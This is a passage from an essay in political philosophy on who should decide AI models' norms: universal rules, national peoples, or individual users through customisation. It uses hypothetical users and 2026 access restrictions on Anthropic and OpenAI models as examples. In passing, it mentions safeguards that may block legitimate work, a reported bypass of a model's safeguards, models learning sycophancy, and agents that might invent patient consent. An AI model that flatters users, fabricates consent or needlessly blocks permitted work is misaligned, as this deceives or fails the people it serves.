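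Part of Gabriel's claim still holds in a different form. In September 2026, the Saudi-backed company Humain presented an Arabic model that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built for it. A people that adapts somebody else's model also takes on much of what the model learned in general training. A few thousand sample answers can teach it Tavi forms of address without changing what it treats as a sensible career or a well-argued essay. General training is therefore a little like the Internet's protocols, which is a reason for common rules on what developers must disclose about that training and how they test its results in different languages. It gives little reason for a common rule on what to tell Nadia about leaving her religion, because a developer can easily change that sort of answer for one country.

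If Gabriel had been right, though, and nobody could adapt a model for one country, Nadia's people could not have their own rule, but somebody would still have to choose the rule for everyone. Satellite radio signals, for example, cross borders, so no country can regulate them alone. Countries instead negotiate over frequencies at the International Telecommunication Union, where each member state has one vote. If models could not be adapted locally, the case for letting peoples adapt them at home would be weaker, but a share in deciding universal norms would matter more to those peoples.

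Gabriel's point about oppression does not depend on indivisibility, and it is more urgent when models can be adapted cheaply. If Nadia's government can retrain a free model to turn her away, it no longer has to persuade a foreign company to do it. But cosmopolitans already had their objection to such a model, and it would apply equally if only people in her country had ever used it.

### A shared global structure

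Perhaps what matters is that one system affects everyone, whether or not someone could divide it. Beitz's argument from trade required only that countries' dealings produce substantial benefits and burdens that would not exist if each country kept to itself, not that countries had merged into a single economy. Pogge, in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, likewise ties his concern with global inequality to the world's present political and economic interdependence. A model used in nearly every country clearly meets Beitz's condition, but it is less clear that this adds anything to what trade had already established.

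Rawls held that justice is mainly about a society's "basic structure", meaning its major political and economic institutions. Many of his followers conclude that people in different countries do not owe each other equal shares, because the world as a whole has no such structure. Arash Abizadeh replies in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (2007) that they confuse the site of justice with its scope. The site is what principles of justice govern, such as tax laws, and the scope is the range of people who have claims of justice on one another. Justice may be mainly about institutions and still apply to people who do not yet share them.

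Abizadeh finds three definitions of the basic structure in Rawls and argues that justice is global on any of them:

- *Cooperation.* The basic structure consists of the institutions that set the terms on which people cooperate. Abizadeh argues that these institutions are a means of making people's dealings fair. If people deal with each other across borders without such institutions, justice requires them to create some.
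- *Pervasive impact.* The basic structure consists of the institutions that profoundly affect people's chances in life. Foreign and international institutions plainly do this already.
- *Coercion.* The basic structure consists of the institutions that force people to obey, and these include the border controls that Abizadeh cites against Blake.

His argument about cooperation is that if only people who already cooperate on fair terms had claims of justice, people who are treated unfairly would have no claim, precisely because of that treatment.

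Pervasive impact is the definition that fits AI best. A model that teaches children, advises patients and screens job applicants in a hundred countries affects many people's chances in life. Some of them never use it, like Bikram, the Nepali builder whose wage complaint is played down by a ministry's chatbot. Abizadeh notes that institutions generally affect people who take no part in them. In his example, one society pollutes the air and poisons lakes downstream in another society with which it has no dealings. Someone who cares about impact will think the second society has a complaint.

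But if Abizadeh is right, the scope of justice was already global in 2007, years before ChatGPT. AI models are another institution for principles of justice to govern, but they do not bring any new people within the scope of those principles. Beitz later went further and dropped interdependence as a condition of justice, because he worried that requiring it would arbitrarily favour the status quo. On his later view, Nadia and Joana would have claims on each other even if their countries had never traded.

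Globally deployed models therefore strengthen the cosmopolitan case most against someone who thinks justice depends on pervasive impact but doubts that foreign institutions have enough of it. Rawls came close to this position in his later work, where he traced a people's wealth mainly to its own political culture. This explanation would be harder to believe for a country whose schools, clinics and banks all ran on models from two foreign companies.

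Even then, a conclusion about fair shares does not determine who should write the rules, and the same is true of the argument from birthplace. Young infers from much the same facts about interdependence that peoples should share in deciding.

### Norms whose effects cross borders

Another argument for universal norms starts from the people they affect. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose that a system should follow the will of everyone it affects, so one that affects all of humanity should follow the will of humanity. They define this will as the combined considered preferences of every human being, which gives peoples no separate place in it. They leave open how to turn billions of preferences into one decision.

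It makes more sense to apply the principle to each of a model's many norms separately than to the model as a whole, because the norms differ in how far their effects reach. A leading model affects people almost everywhere, so applying the principle to the whole model might seem to leave every rule to humanity at large. Applying it to one norm means asking who would bear the effects if a single people made an exception to that norm at home.

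| Norm for AI models | Who bears the effects of one people's exception | Does this support a universal rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help make a virus more contagious | Anyone, anywhere | Yes, and one exception could defeat the rule |
| Refuse to help criminals break into computer systems | Owners and users of systems in any country | Yes, with room for people who test their own systems |
| Agents must identify themselves as AI to strangers | Whoever the agent contacts | Yes, for contacts abroad |
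| Refuse to write fake news reports for use in elections | Voters who see them | Yes, when the voters live in another country |
| Give sound advice on when to take antibiotics | Mostly the patient, but resistant bacteria spread | Yes, for a minimum standard |
| Summarise migrant workers' complaints accurately | The workers, and relatives abroad who live on their wages | To some extent |
| Explain how people leave a religion | The user, her family and her community | No |
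| Follow local etiquette | The user and the people around her | No |

The cosmopolitan case is strongest for pathogens, because someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs only one model that will help. If ninety-nine peoples forbid such help and one allows it, he will use the model that is allowed to help. Developers already take special care here. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automatic checks for misuse in biology and cybersecurity that run while the model is writing. In higher-risk cases, if a check detects a possible violation, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and can withhold the answer. OpenAI warns that these safeguards may sometimes block legitimate work, since testing a system's defences can look like attacking it.

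A company's own rule cannot protect everyone if other developers ignore it or users can retrain an open-weight model to drop it. So the easier it becomes to make separate versions of AI, the more the world needs a common rule on pathogens. That rule would have to bind developers in many countries, so in practice their governments would have to agree to it. This is a reason for peoples to share in deciding the rule, but not for each to have a veto, since one veto could leave everyone exposed.

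Agents, models that act for a user by sending messages or buying things, need a different kind of rule. Suppose a shop in Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary decent society, tells its agent to phone customers in Portugal and pretend to be human. Kazanistan may accept this practice at home, but the customers being deceived are in Portugal. One workable norm would require agents to follow the law of the place where their actions take effect. It would apply to agents everywhere and still let countries have different laws, much as French drivers keep left when they visit Britain.

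Spillover doesn't support the norm that matters most to Nadia. If a model tells her how people leave her religion, the effects fall on her and on people close to her, most of whom live in her country. Her government might argue that what models say abroad also spills over, because believers at home are upset to learn that emigrants have left the faith. But if such distress counted as an effect, almost every norm would spill over, and people in Nadia's country could claim a say in what Joana reads in Lisbon. The principle has to exclude effects that are only disapproval of how others live. It should still count deliberate deception of another country's voters, because that interferes with a decision that belongs to them.

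Spillover therefore gives good support to some universal rules, but the argument is not distinctively cosmopolitan. A defender of self-determination can accept it too, since an epidemic is not any one people's internal affair. Rawls's peoples could also agree to such rules by treaty, as they do on trade.

The complaints of migrant workers like Bikram are an unusual case because the main effect crosses no border but falls on people who may have had no part in their host country's decision. Asking who bears the effects takes these people into account, whereas looking only at cross-border effects would miss them.

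### Users as participants in one practice

Chess players in different countries need the same rules to play each other. Someone might argue similarly that users of one model already share a practice, and that a practice needs common terms so that participants know what to expect.

Sharing a product does not by itself make people participants in a practice. Millions of people own the same make of thermometer, but how one owner uses hers doesn't affect the others. Chatbots are mostly like this. If the model began Nadia's answers with a proverb but not Joana's, neither woman would find it harder to use.

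According to Abizadeh, Brian Barry thought that trade calls only for a fair return in each exchange, and that wider claims of justice need a scheme that provides public goods and meets conditions of reciprocity. Chatbot users do not share such a scheme. Abizadeh objects that justice may itself demand public goods, in which case it makes no sense to treat them as a precondition for claims of justice. On his reading of the cooperation theory, ordinary commercial interaction is enough, but most people who use the same chatbot never interact with each other through it.

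Some exchanges between AI agents require common terms. If an agent at Joana's hospital in Lisbon requests a patient's records from an agent at Nadia's clinic, both sides need to know that neither agent will invent the patient's consent, and that "confidential" means the same thing at both ends. They would need this just as much if the hospital used an American model and the clinic a Chinese one. The interaction creates the need for common terms, so the terms should cover exchanges between agents, whichever models they run on, but need not cover what either model says to a patient about religion.

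Users also compete for access, even if they never meet. A company that has limited computing capacity, or that releases a model in stages, must decide who gets access first. Those decisions affect users jointly, unlike etiquette, and a cosmopolitan will want the terms of access to treat people equally, whatever their nationality. In June 2026 the United States government imposed terms that treated people differently by nationality.

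### Power over other people's models

The wider a model's reach, the more people its developer can affect by changing or withdrawing it. Gabriel himself warns that building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology could lead to domination. A defender of peoples can turn this worry into an argument that runs against the cosmopolitan one:

1. Someone who can change or withdraw a thing that others depend on, without answering to them, has arbitrary power over them.
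2. As more people and institutions come to depend on a model, its developer gains more of this power, and so does the government that can give the developer orders.
3. People have a claim to protection from arbitrary power, which may require a share in controlling it.
4. Therefore a model's global reach strengthens the claim of peoples outside the developer's home country to a say.

Beitz's work also supports this argument. He observed that when ending a relationship would hurt one side much more than the other, the less vulnerable side gains power from being able to threaten to leave. He was thinking of poor countries that sold a few products to a few rich ones, but the same is true of a school system that relies on a foreign company's AI tutor.

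On 12 June 2026, the American government showed how much power a home state can have. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that an export control directive ordered the company to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

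According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but did not specify the concern. The company believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed showed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that this did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this argument, but the order's terms are not in dispute.

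Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, from a single unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked the company to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the American government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. In its announcement of the preview on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It also objected to making the arrangement a long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including "global partners who need them".

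The sources differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI says it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. By early July, after more testing by a Commerce Department centre, OpenAI had announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release models. The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory licensing. According to Fortune (2026), the order directed agencies to set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access.

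So the request is good evidence that one state already has a say over who can use a leading model and when. For about two weeks, it worked almost like a veto. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen the government order a competitor to cut off every foreigner. Young's point that power need not involve direct interference applies here. A company may comply with a request because it knows what an order would look like.

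It is weaker evidence about the norms for what a model tells its users. Both interventions concerned security and access, and neither government nor company reported any demand to change answers about religion, contraception or politics. But a government that can delay a model or remove it from the market is in a strong position to make such demands later.

The Anthropic order should trouble cosmopolitans even more than the OpenAI request, because it made access depend on nationality. Under the order, Anthropic could have kept serving an American with a record of computer crime while cutting off a Portuguese nurse like Joana. The government could reply that a model's ability to find software flaws has effects across borders, and that it already has the legal power to control exports. This explains why the order mentioned foreigners, but it does not make nationality a good measure of danger.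 It is hard to see how Joana could accept losing access on that basis, though American voters need not consult her. On Nagel's view, a state owes no justification to people it does not ask to uphold its laws, so she would have no complaint. Abizadeh calls this implication perverse.

The order also complicates the claim that companies can divide AI as they please. Anthropic could presumably have blocked whole countries, but it had no quick way to tell which customers in Boston were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that assess users' nationality. If companies build such controls, they will routinely sort AI users by an accident of birth.

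However, reach alone does not create domination. A popular film reaches hundreds of millions of people, but no clinic depends on it to keep working. The argument depends on how badly people need a particular model and how easily they can replace it. Free open-weight models and national models therefore weaken it for the same reason that they weaken Gabriel's argument from indivisibility. Ting, the founder of Votee AI, told Gordon that AI has become so essential that "you don't want to be tethered to anybody else who can turn it off." Gordon suggests that sovereignty in AI may be less about control than about choice. If the Tavi schools can replace their tutor over a weekend, they need a vote on how the company runs it less.

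Few institutions can do that yet, and switching from OpenAI to Anthropic does not help anyone who fears the American government. Switching to a Chinese company's service means depending on another powerful state. A downloaded model is safer because no government can easily switch it off from abroad, but running it takes expensive chips and skilled staff. Small and poor peoples are likely to have the fewest alternatives, so they have a stronger claim to a say than countries that can build their own models.

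Foreign users can mainly claim protection against sudden changes and withdrawals. A hospital in Lisbon has an interest in receiving notice and reasons, and in essential services continuing for a period, regardless of how the model handles etiquette. Anthropic accepts that the US government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to use a transparent and fair process set out in law. OpenAI says it is working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. Either process could protect American companies without giving foreign users any way to object.

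A cosmopolitan could propose letting anyone who loses access challenge the order, whatever their nationality. But Joana is unlikely to bring a case in Washington over a model her hospital rents, whereas Portugal could bring one for all its patients at once. Nadia would have to hope that her government took up her case, or that another country's challenge restored access for everyone.

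## Letting each user choose instead of each people

A company that can run a separate version of its model for every country can also run one for every user. Nadia would not have to wait for her government to take up her case. She could open the settings of her own account and tell the assistant what kind of adviser she wants. This is customisation, which means adapting a model's behaviour to the wishes of one user. As a proposal about who should decide, it has four parts:

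1. A short list of universal limits binds every model and every user.
2. Within those limits, each adult chooses the outlook from which her assistant advises her, and she can change it whenever she likes.
3. No people, government or relative may make that choice for her or lock it.
4. Until she chooses, the assistant follows a default.

Cosmopolitans have good reason to like letting each user choose. Nadia can have a secular adviser while her brother has one that reasons from scripture, and neither gains any power over the other. A devout emigrant in Lisbon gets the religious advice she wants. Someone with a mixed life like the one Waldron describes can take guidance on marriage from one tradition and on work from another, which no national version would offer. The same rule applies to Nadia and Joana regardless of where each was born.

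### Three tiers and three kinds of pluralism

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of the idea in *Personalisation within bounds*, a few months after ChatGPT's release. They argued that companies were already tailoring models to particular people without admitting it, because post-training relied on ratings from small groups of paid workers, mostly in the United States. In one OpenAI project, five contractors had supplied half the data. Kirk and colleagues called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and thought that users should do the tailoring themselves, including of a model's values as well as its style and what it remembers about them.

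Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of rules: national or supranational law, then the company's own restrictions and requirements, and finally the user's wishes. A lower tier can never override a higher one. Their examples for the top tier are terrorist material, sexual abuse of children and threats of violence, which are illegal almost everywhere. But they also say that the top tier depends on the jurisdiction, so in Nadia's country it could include the law against leaving the faith, which would then override her setting. A cosmopolitan has to replace national law in the top tier with universal limits, a large change that a company cannot make alone in a country whose government can block its service.

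*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives the idea more precise terms by distinguishing three things people may want from a pluralistic model. Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to leave the religion she grew up in.

- *Overton pluralism.* The model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
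- *Steerable pluralism.* The model answers faithfully from an outlook that somebody has specified.
- *Distributional pluralism.* The model gives each answer about as often as the members of a chosen population would.

Customisation is a form of steerable pluralism in which the user steers the model. A model whose answers matched opinion in Nadia's country would be distributionally pluralistic, and she would probably hear from it most of the time that leaving is wrong.

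A model can also match a population overall while serving its members badly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80 per cent of people prefer option A, and in the other 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures would still give the correct overall figure of 50 per cent, but its figure for each group would be off by 60 percentage points.

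### What users can set now

Current products mostly customise with text. The user writes a few sentences about herself and how she wants the assistant to respond, and the software gives them to the model in each new conversation. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) calls these custom instructions and pairs them with memory, which keeps details from earlier use. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, although the features and controls vary by region. Microsoft offers the same two tools in Copilot, its assistant for work and school accounts. None of this requires retraining, so one model can serve all users.

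Users can change more than tone, since an explicit instruction can override even objectivity. OpenAI reasons that the user can see the change because she asked for it. Yet OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises to protect objectivity in customisation as well as localisation. Both statements can hold if the promise covers changes that the company makes or the software infers, but not those the user requests. On that reading, Nadia at seventeen could tell ChatGPT to answer every religious question from within her faith.

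In products that other companies build on the model, the developer's instructions outrank the user's. OpenAI expects that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That may happen with apps people choose, but competition does little to help a pupil whose school has chosen the app for her.

### How faithfully models adopt a user's values

A setting is useful only if the model follows it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, using ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, security and self-direction. They wrote dilemmas in which two values conflict and had another model score how strongly each answer expressed each value. When the models had no special instructions, tradition ranked sixth of ten for both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, and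 power ranked ninth or tenth. When the researchers told each model to reason as a person governed entirely by one named value, that value ranked first in all 20 tests.

So a model can adopt an outlook it does not start with, at least when the outlook is that simple. But Zhang and colleagues also found that models criticise some values more readily than others. All ten models they tested criticised tradition or conformity when invited to, but when invited to criticise self-direction or universalism (concern for all people and for nature), their assessments stayed neutral or favourable on average. The assistant Nadia's brother uses may therefore give up his values under questioning more readily than hers gives up her commitment to independence. The researchers did not run this test on models instructed to hold a particular value, and such an instruction might remove the difference.

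People hold many values at different strengths, and models handle that less well. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could express a value to a requested degree, from strong rejection to strong support. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a long way in both directions, while Claude Sonnet 4 moved little, especially when asked to reject a value. The models' expression of conformity barely shifted in any direction. When the researchers requested five values at once, the one marked strongest dominated the answers, and instructions to reject other values mostly just weakened the models' support for those values.

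Suppose Nadia writes that independence matters most to her, but that she also cares about her family's good opinion and wants to keep the fasts. The assistant may respond mainly to the first part. Waldron's cosmopolitan, who draws on several cultures, would then be harder to serve than a person with one creed.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Mind the Gap*. They gave each of 24 models a ranking of 16 values, taken from that model's own earlier answers, and checked whether its choices in dilemmas then followed the ranking more closely. A few models improved slightly, but many got worse. They also cite earlier work in which a similar method improved the match by about 23 per cent with three values but only 4 per cent with six. Because *Mind the Gap* tested models on their own rankings, its results bear only indirectly on how models treat a user's values.

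Part of the problem may lie in post-training, which often uses a separate reward model to score possible answers. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), even with a full profile of a user's values and preferred style, the best reward model picked the answer that suited her only about 75 per cent of the time. With no information about her, it did so 42 per cent of the time.

A model can also change its answers a lot without representing the user's views accurately. Wu and Bodhwani point out that it may respond to a label with a stereotype. The instruction "Answer from within my faith" could produce the views of the strictest clerics, when the user had in mind the Moroccan Islamist women who argue from the Quran that women belong in public life. To check for this, researchers would have to ask users whether the answers reflect what they believe, but most of the work on steering that Wu and Bodhwani survey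 compares models with countries or demographic groups.

There is some evidence that stated values are a better guide than group membership. Kim and colleagues had three models predict the most common survey answers of 22 demographic groups. The models were two to five percentage points more accurate when given a profile of a group's values, drawn from a small sample of its answers, than when given the group's name. The gain is small and the study tested groups rather than individuals, but it suggests that an assistant can learn something from a user's account of what she cares about that it can't learn from her nationality.

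### People who never open the settings

Many people leave settings as they find them. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had started enrolling new staff in its pension plan unless they opted out. Of these staff, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before the change. If people treat the settings of AI assistants the same way, the default will determine what most of them hear, and whoever writes it will have most of the power. The people who most need to change the default may not be the ones who do. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that sophisticated personalisation may mainly benefit users who are good with technology.

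A company could make every new user choose before her first conversation. Fewer people would depend on the default, but somebody would have to write the menu, and a user choosing between "religious" and "secular" would not learn much about the advice she would get. The company could instead guess from what it knows about similar users. Kirk and colleagues mention this as a solution for new users and warn that it can turn into profiling by demography or location. If the company assumes that Nadia is devout because of where she logs in, her answers again depend on her birthplace, this time without a vote by her people.

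Many users will stay with the default, so it seems better to choose one that serves them tolerably whatever they believe. A default that sets out the main views on leaving a religion, together with the law, gives users who state no preference something to work with, unlike a default of refusal. People who know the place can also improve defaults. The Tavi panel, for example, might get the model to ask Ilin about her grandmother. Such a panel is still useful when users can customise the model, but it does not have the final say over what Ilin hears.

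Old choices can work like defaults too. At 24, Nadia may have forgotten the instruction she wrote at 17 and wonder why the assistant always sends her back to scripture. An occasional private reminder of her settings would solve this.

### Wishes formed under pressure

Nadia's cousin Samira married at eighteen. She tells her assistant that whenever she complains about her husband, it should remind her of a wife's duty to obey. Perhaps she believes in that duty, or perhaps she has learned that complaining makes things worse and has trained herself to want less. Philosophers call wishes that people have adjusted to poor options "adaptive preferences", and an assistant that acts on them may help keep Samira in that position.

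Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences mix values with social pressure, addiction and passing fashions. A person who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to other people's expectations, and her choice looks the same in either case. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent people's values more richly, including the reasons behind them. In one of their examples, a user asks about health, and the assistant works out that she cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

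Samira's assistant could similarly ask what she hopes obedience will bring her, as a good friend might. But if it decides that her stated wish is not her real one and acts on what it takes to be the real one, the company has taken back the choice it gave her. Edelman and colleagues intend their approach to leave people free to pursue their own idea of a good life, but it is hard to see how a company could sort Samira's values from her fears without relying on some idea of its own. Herr describes Egyptian women who work at being modest and humble. They would have good reason to resent a machine that treated that effort as a sign that something was wrong.

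A safer response is to restrict what any setting can hide. The universal limits could require every assistant to give information about violence and medical care, and to explain how to change the setting, whatever outlook the user has chosen. Samira's assistant could keep reminding her of her duties, but if she said that her husband had hit her, it would have to tell her where to get help. This would not free her from the pressure, but neither would giving the choice to her people, since those who benefit from her obedience would also have votes.

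### Classrooms and courts

If every child's AI tutor followed the family's settings, one pupil in a history class would learn that the country had fought a war of liberation and another that it had invaded its neighbour, and the teacher would have no common lesson to discuss. The pupils could all hear both accounts, but somebody would have to make that decision for the whole class.

Courts have even less room for personal settings. Suppose two brothers dispute their father's will, and a model summarises the testimony. The summary cannot follow either brother's values. It should not follow the judge's either, because if she had asked her assistant to respect tradition, the summary might make the elder son's case look stronger than it was. The model has to follow the same rule for both brothers, and both need to know what that rule is.

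Supporters of customisation should concede this. Their proposal suits advice a person seeks for herself, but schools, courts and welfare offices have to make decisions for everyone they serve. The argument from self-determination also gives a people its strongest claim to set the norms in these institutions. The principle that Konya and colleagues propose supports a similar division, because a school's AI tutor mostly affects people nearby. The Tavi council could therefore govern the school tutor while Ilin governs the assistant on her phone.

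Governments will not always keep to the line cosmopolitans want. Nadia's government could classify every assistant as an educational service and claim control of them all. Children are another difficulty, because the proposal gives the choice to adults. A fifteen-year-old with doubts about her faith would depend on what her parents, the law or the company decided for her.

### Effects on other people

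Nadia's father has an assistant too. He has told it that he is the head of the family and wants help keeping his children in the faith. One evening he gives it a copy of Nadia's messages and asks it to look for signs of doubt, so his settings now affect her more than her own do.

A universal limit can deal with this fairly well. No setting should let an assistant help one adult spy on another, just as none should let it help him threaten her. The person harmed is easy to identify, and her complaint does not depend on any view about religion.

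Slower effects are harder to deal with. If each person's assistant always argues from that person's outlook, neighbours may stop hearing one another's reasons. Kirk and colleagues warn of echo chambers and a loss of social cohesion, though their evidence comes from social media and search engines, which choose what people see from what others have written. Models pose a further danger because training on human approval can teach them to agree with whoever is typing. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that this tendency can remove disagreement from each conversation, even if the developer took many people's views into account in training.

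But a user can choose an assistant's outlook without asking it to agree with him. Nadia's brother might want an assistant that tells him when he falls short of his faith's demands. He might also want it to explain fairly why his sister left, so that he can talk to her. The limits could require every assistant to describe opposing views accurately when a user asks about them. This would not help users who never ask, and a people may reasonably worry about losing a common public life. Still, if each people chose one outlook for all its members' assistants, that would also create an echo chamber, and it would include the whole country.

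### Who writes the limits

The list of limits was supposed to be short, but it now has to cover violence, medical care, spying and the fair description of opposing views, as well as weapons and other dangers that cross borders. Somebody must write the list and then decide, for example, whether it counts as spying when a son wants to keep track of his mother who has dementia.

The early proposals left this question open. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that steerable pluralism requires someone to decide which outlooks are acceptable, and that the choice may be subjective or arbitrary. Kirk and colleagues would allow a rude assistant but not a racist one, and suggest that political views might vary within the limits of liberal democratic values. Those limits would be a problem for Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary decent society, where a citizen might want an assistant that shared her belief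 that only Muslims should hold the highest offices. Beyond content that is already illegal, Kirk and colleagues do not say what principles should settle such cases.

One reason OpenAI gives for leaving as much as possible to users is that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society. Customisation reduces the number of moral questions a company has to answer for everybody. But the remaining questions include some of the most disputed, and OpenAI's staff still make the final decision on them.

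A cosmopolitan can more easily justify the remaining decisions if they limit what assistants do and leave users' outlooks alone as far as possible. The ban on helping Nadia's father search her messages is justified by what the search would do to her. A ban on his believing that daughters should obey, or on an assistant that discusses religion with him on that basis, would need a much more controversial defence. The same approach would let the citizen of Kazanistan have her assistant, as long as it did not help her threaten Christian candidates.

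This helps in deciding what the limits should be but does not give anyone the authority to set them. Konya and colleagues' principle would assign that task to humanity as a whole, since the limits apply to everyone. Peoples can reply that they are owed a share in the decision for the reasons Young gives. Giving each user control of her own settings does not answer this claim, because she can choose freely among the available settings and still object that she had no part in deciding which ones are available.

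### Kukathas and the freedom to leave

Chandran Kukathas bases his view on freedom of association and asks mainly that groups let dissenters leave. In his view, a group has authority over people only because they continue to belong to it, so nobody needs to make it liberal as long as it cannot stop them from leaving. He adds that the freedom to leave means little unless a wider society is willing to accept those who go.

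Changing a setting might seem an ideal way to leave. It takes a minute, and no foreign government has to give Nadia a visa. Unlike emigration, it also lets her get secular advice while still living with her family and attending prayers with her mother. The freedom to leave that Kukathas defends mainly helps people who are ready to go, whereas a setting can help someone who is still deciding.

But it can do this only if nobody else finds out. According to OpenAI, when a user changes her custom instructions in ChatGPT, the old ones stay in her chat history until she clears those conversations, and her instructions are included if she exports her data. Anyone who gets into Nadia's account might see that she used to ask for answers from within her faith and now asks for a secular adviser. In a country that punishes leaving the faith, this is close to a confession. A universal rule that gave every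 adult the same information would expose her less, because she would not have to declare an outlook to get an answer. Her questions would still be in the history, but she could say that she was curious or was asking for a friend.

Kukathas thinks that having a lot to lose by leaving a group does not by itself make a person unfree to leave. A well-known test case involves the Hutterites, a Christian group who hold their property in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men whom a Hutterite colony had expelled after they joined another church had no right to a share of its assets, although they had worked there all their lives. Kymlicka, by contrast, sees such rules as a serious obstacle to leaving.

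If Nadia's father found her new setting and stopped paying for her nursing course, Kukathas would apparently still consider her free to leave. He could not say the same if the police found it and arrested her, because a state that punishes people for leaving denies them the freedom on which his theory depends. Under his theory, then, her government's law is wrong, but she has little protection from her father. Yet the two threats may be equally effective at deterring someone from changing the setting.

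Better design would reduce the danger. An assistant could apply a user's request to one conversation without storing it, keep no dated record of earlier settings, and avoid mentioning the user's outlook when someone else might be reading. These measures would protect the user better from a father who picks up an unlocked phone than from a court that can order the company to hand over its records.

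### What the setting does for Nadia

Customisation gives Nadia an answer now, without her having to win a majority in a country where it is dangerous to argue her case, or wait for anyone to establish whether her government speaks for her people. She can differ from her compatriots on religion alone. If she later returns to the faith, she can change the setting back without anyone's permission.

Giving a people a say offers none of this to a member in the minority. Under local adaptation, she gets the rule that others chose, and in a global assembly, her delegate may vote against what she wants.

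She controls only her own account. The tutor at her nursing college follows the college's instructions. If her government orders OpenAI to remove the secular option, the company's exception for legal compliance may allow it to obey, and one user has little bargaining power. She also has no influence over the default her younger sister will start with.

Above all, offering the setting does not make it safe for Nadia to use. Her compatriots could do more about that than any software company. If they came to accept that people may leave the faith, and got the law changed, Nadia could ask her question in front of her father.
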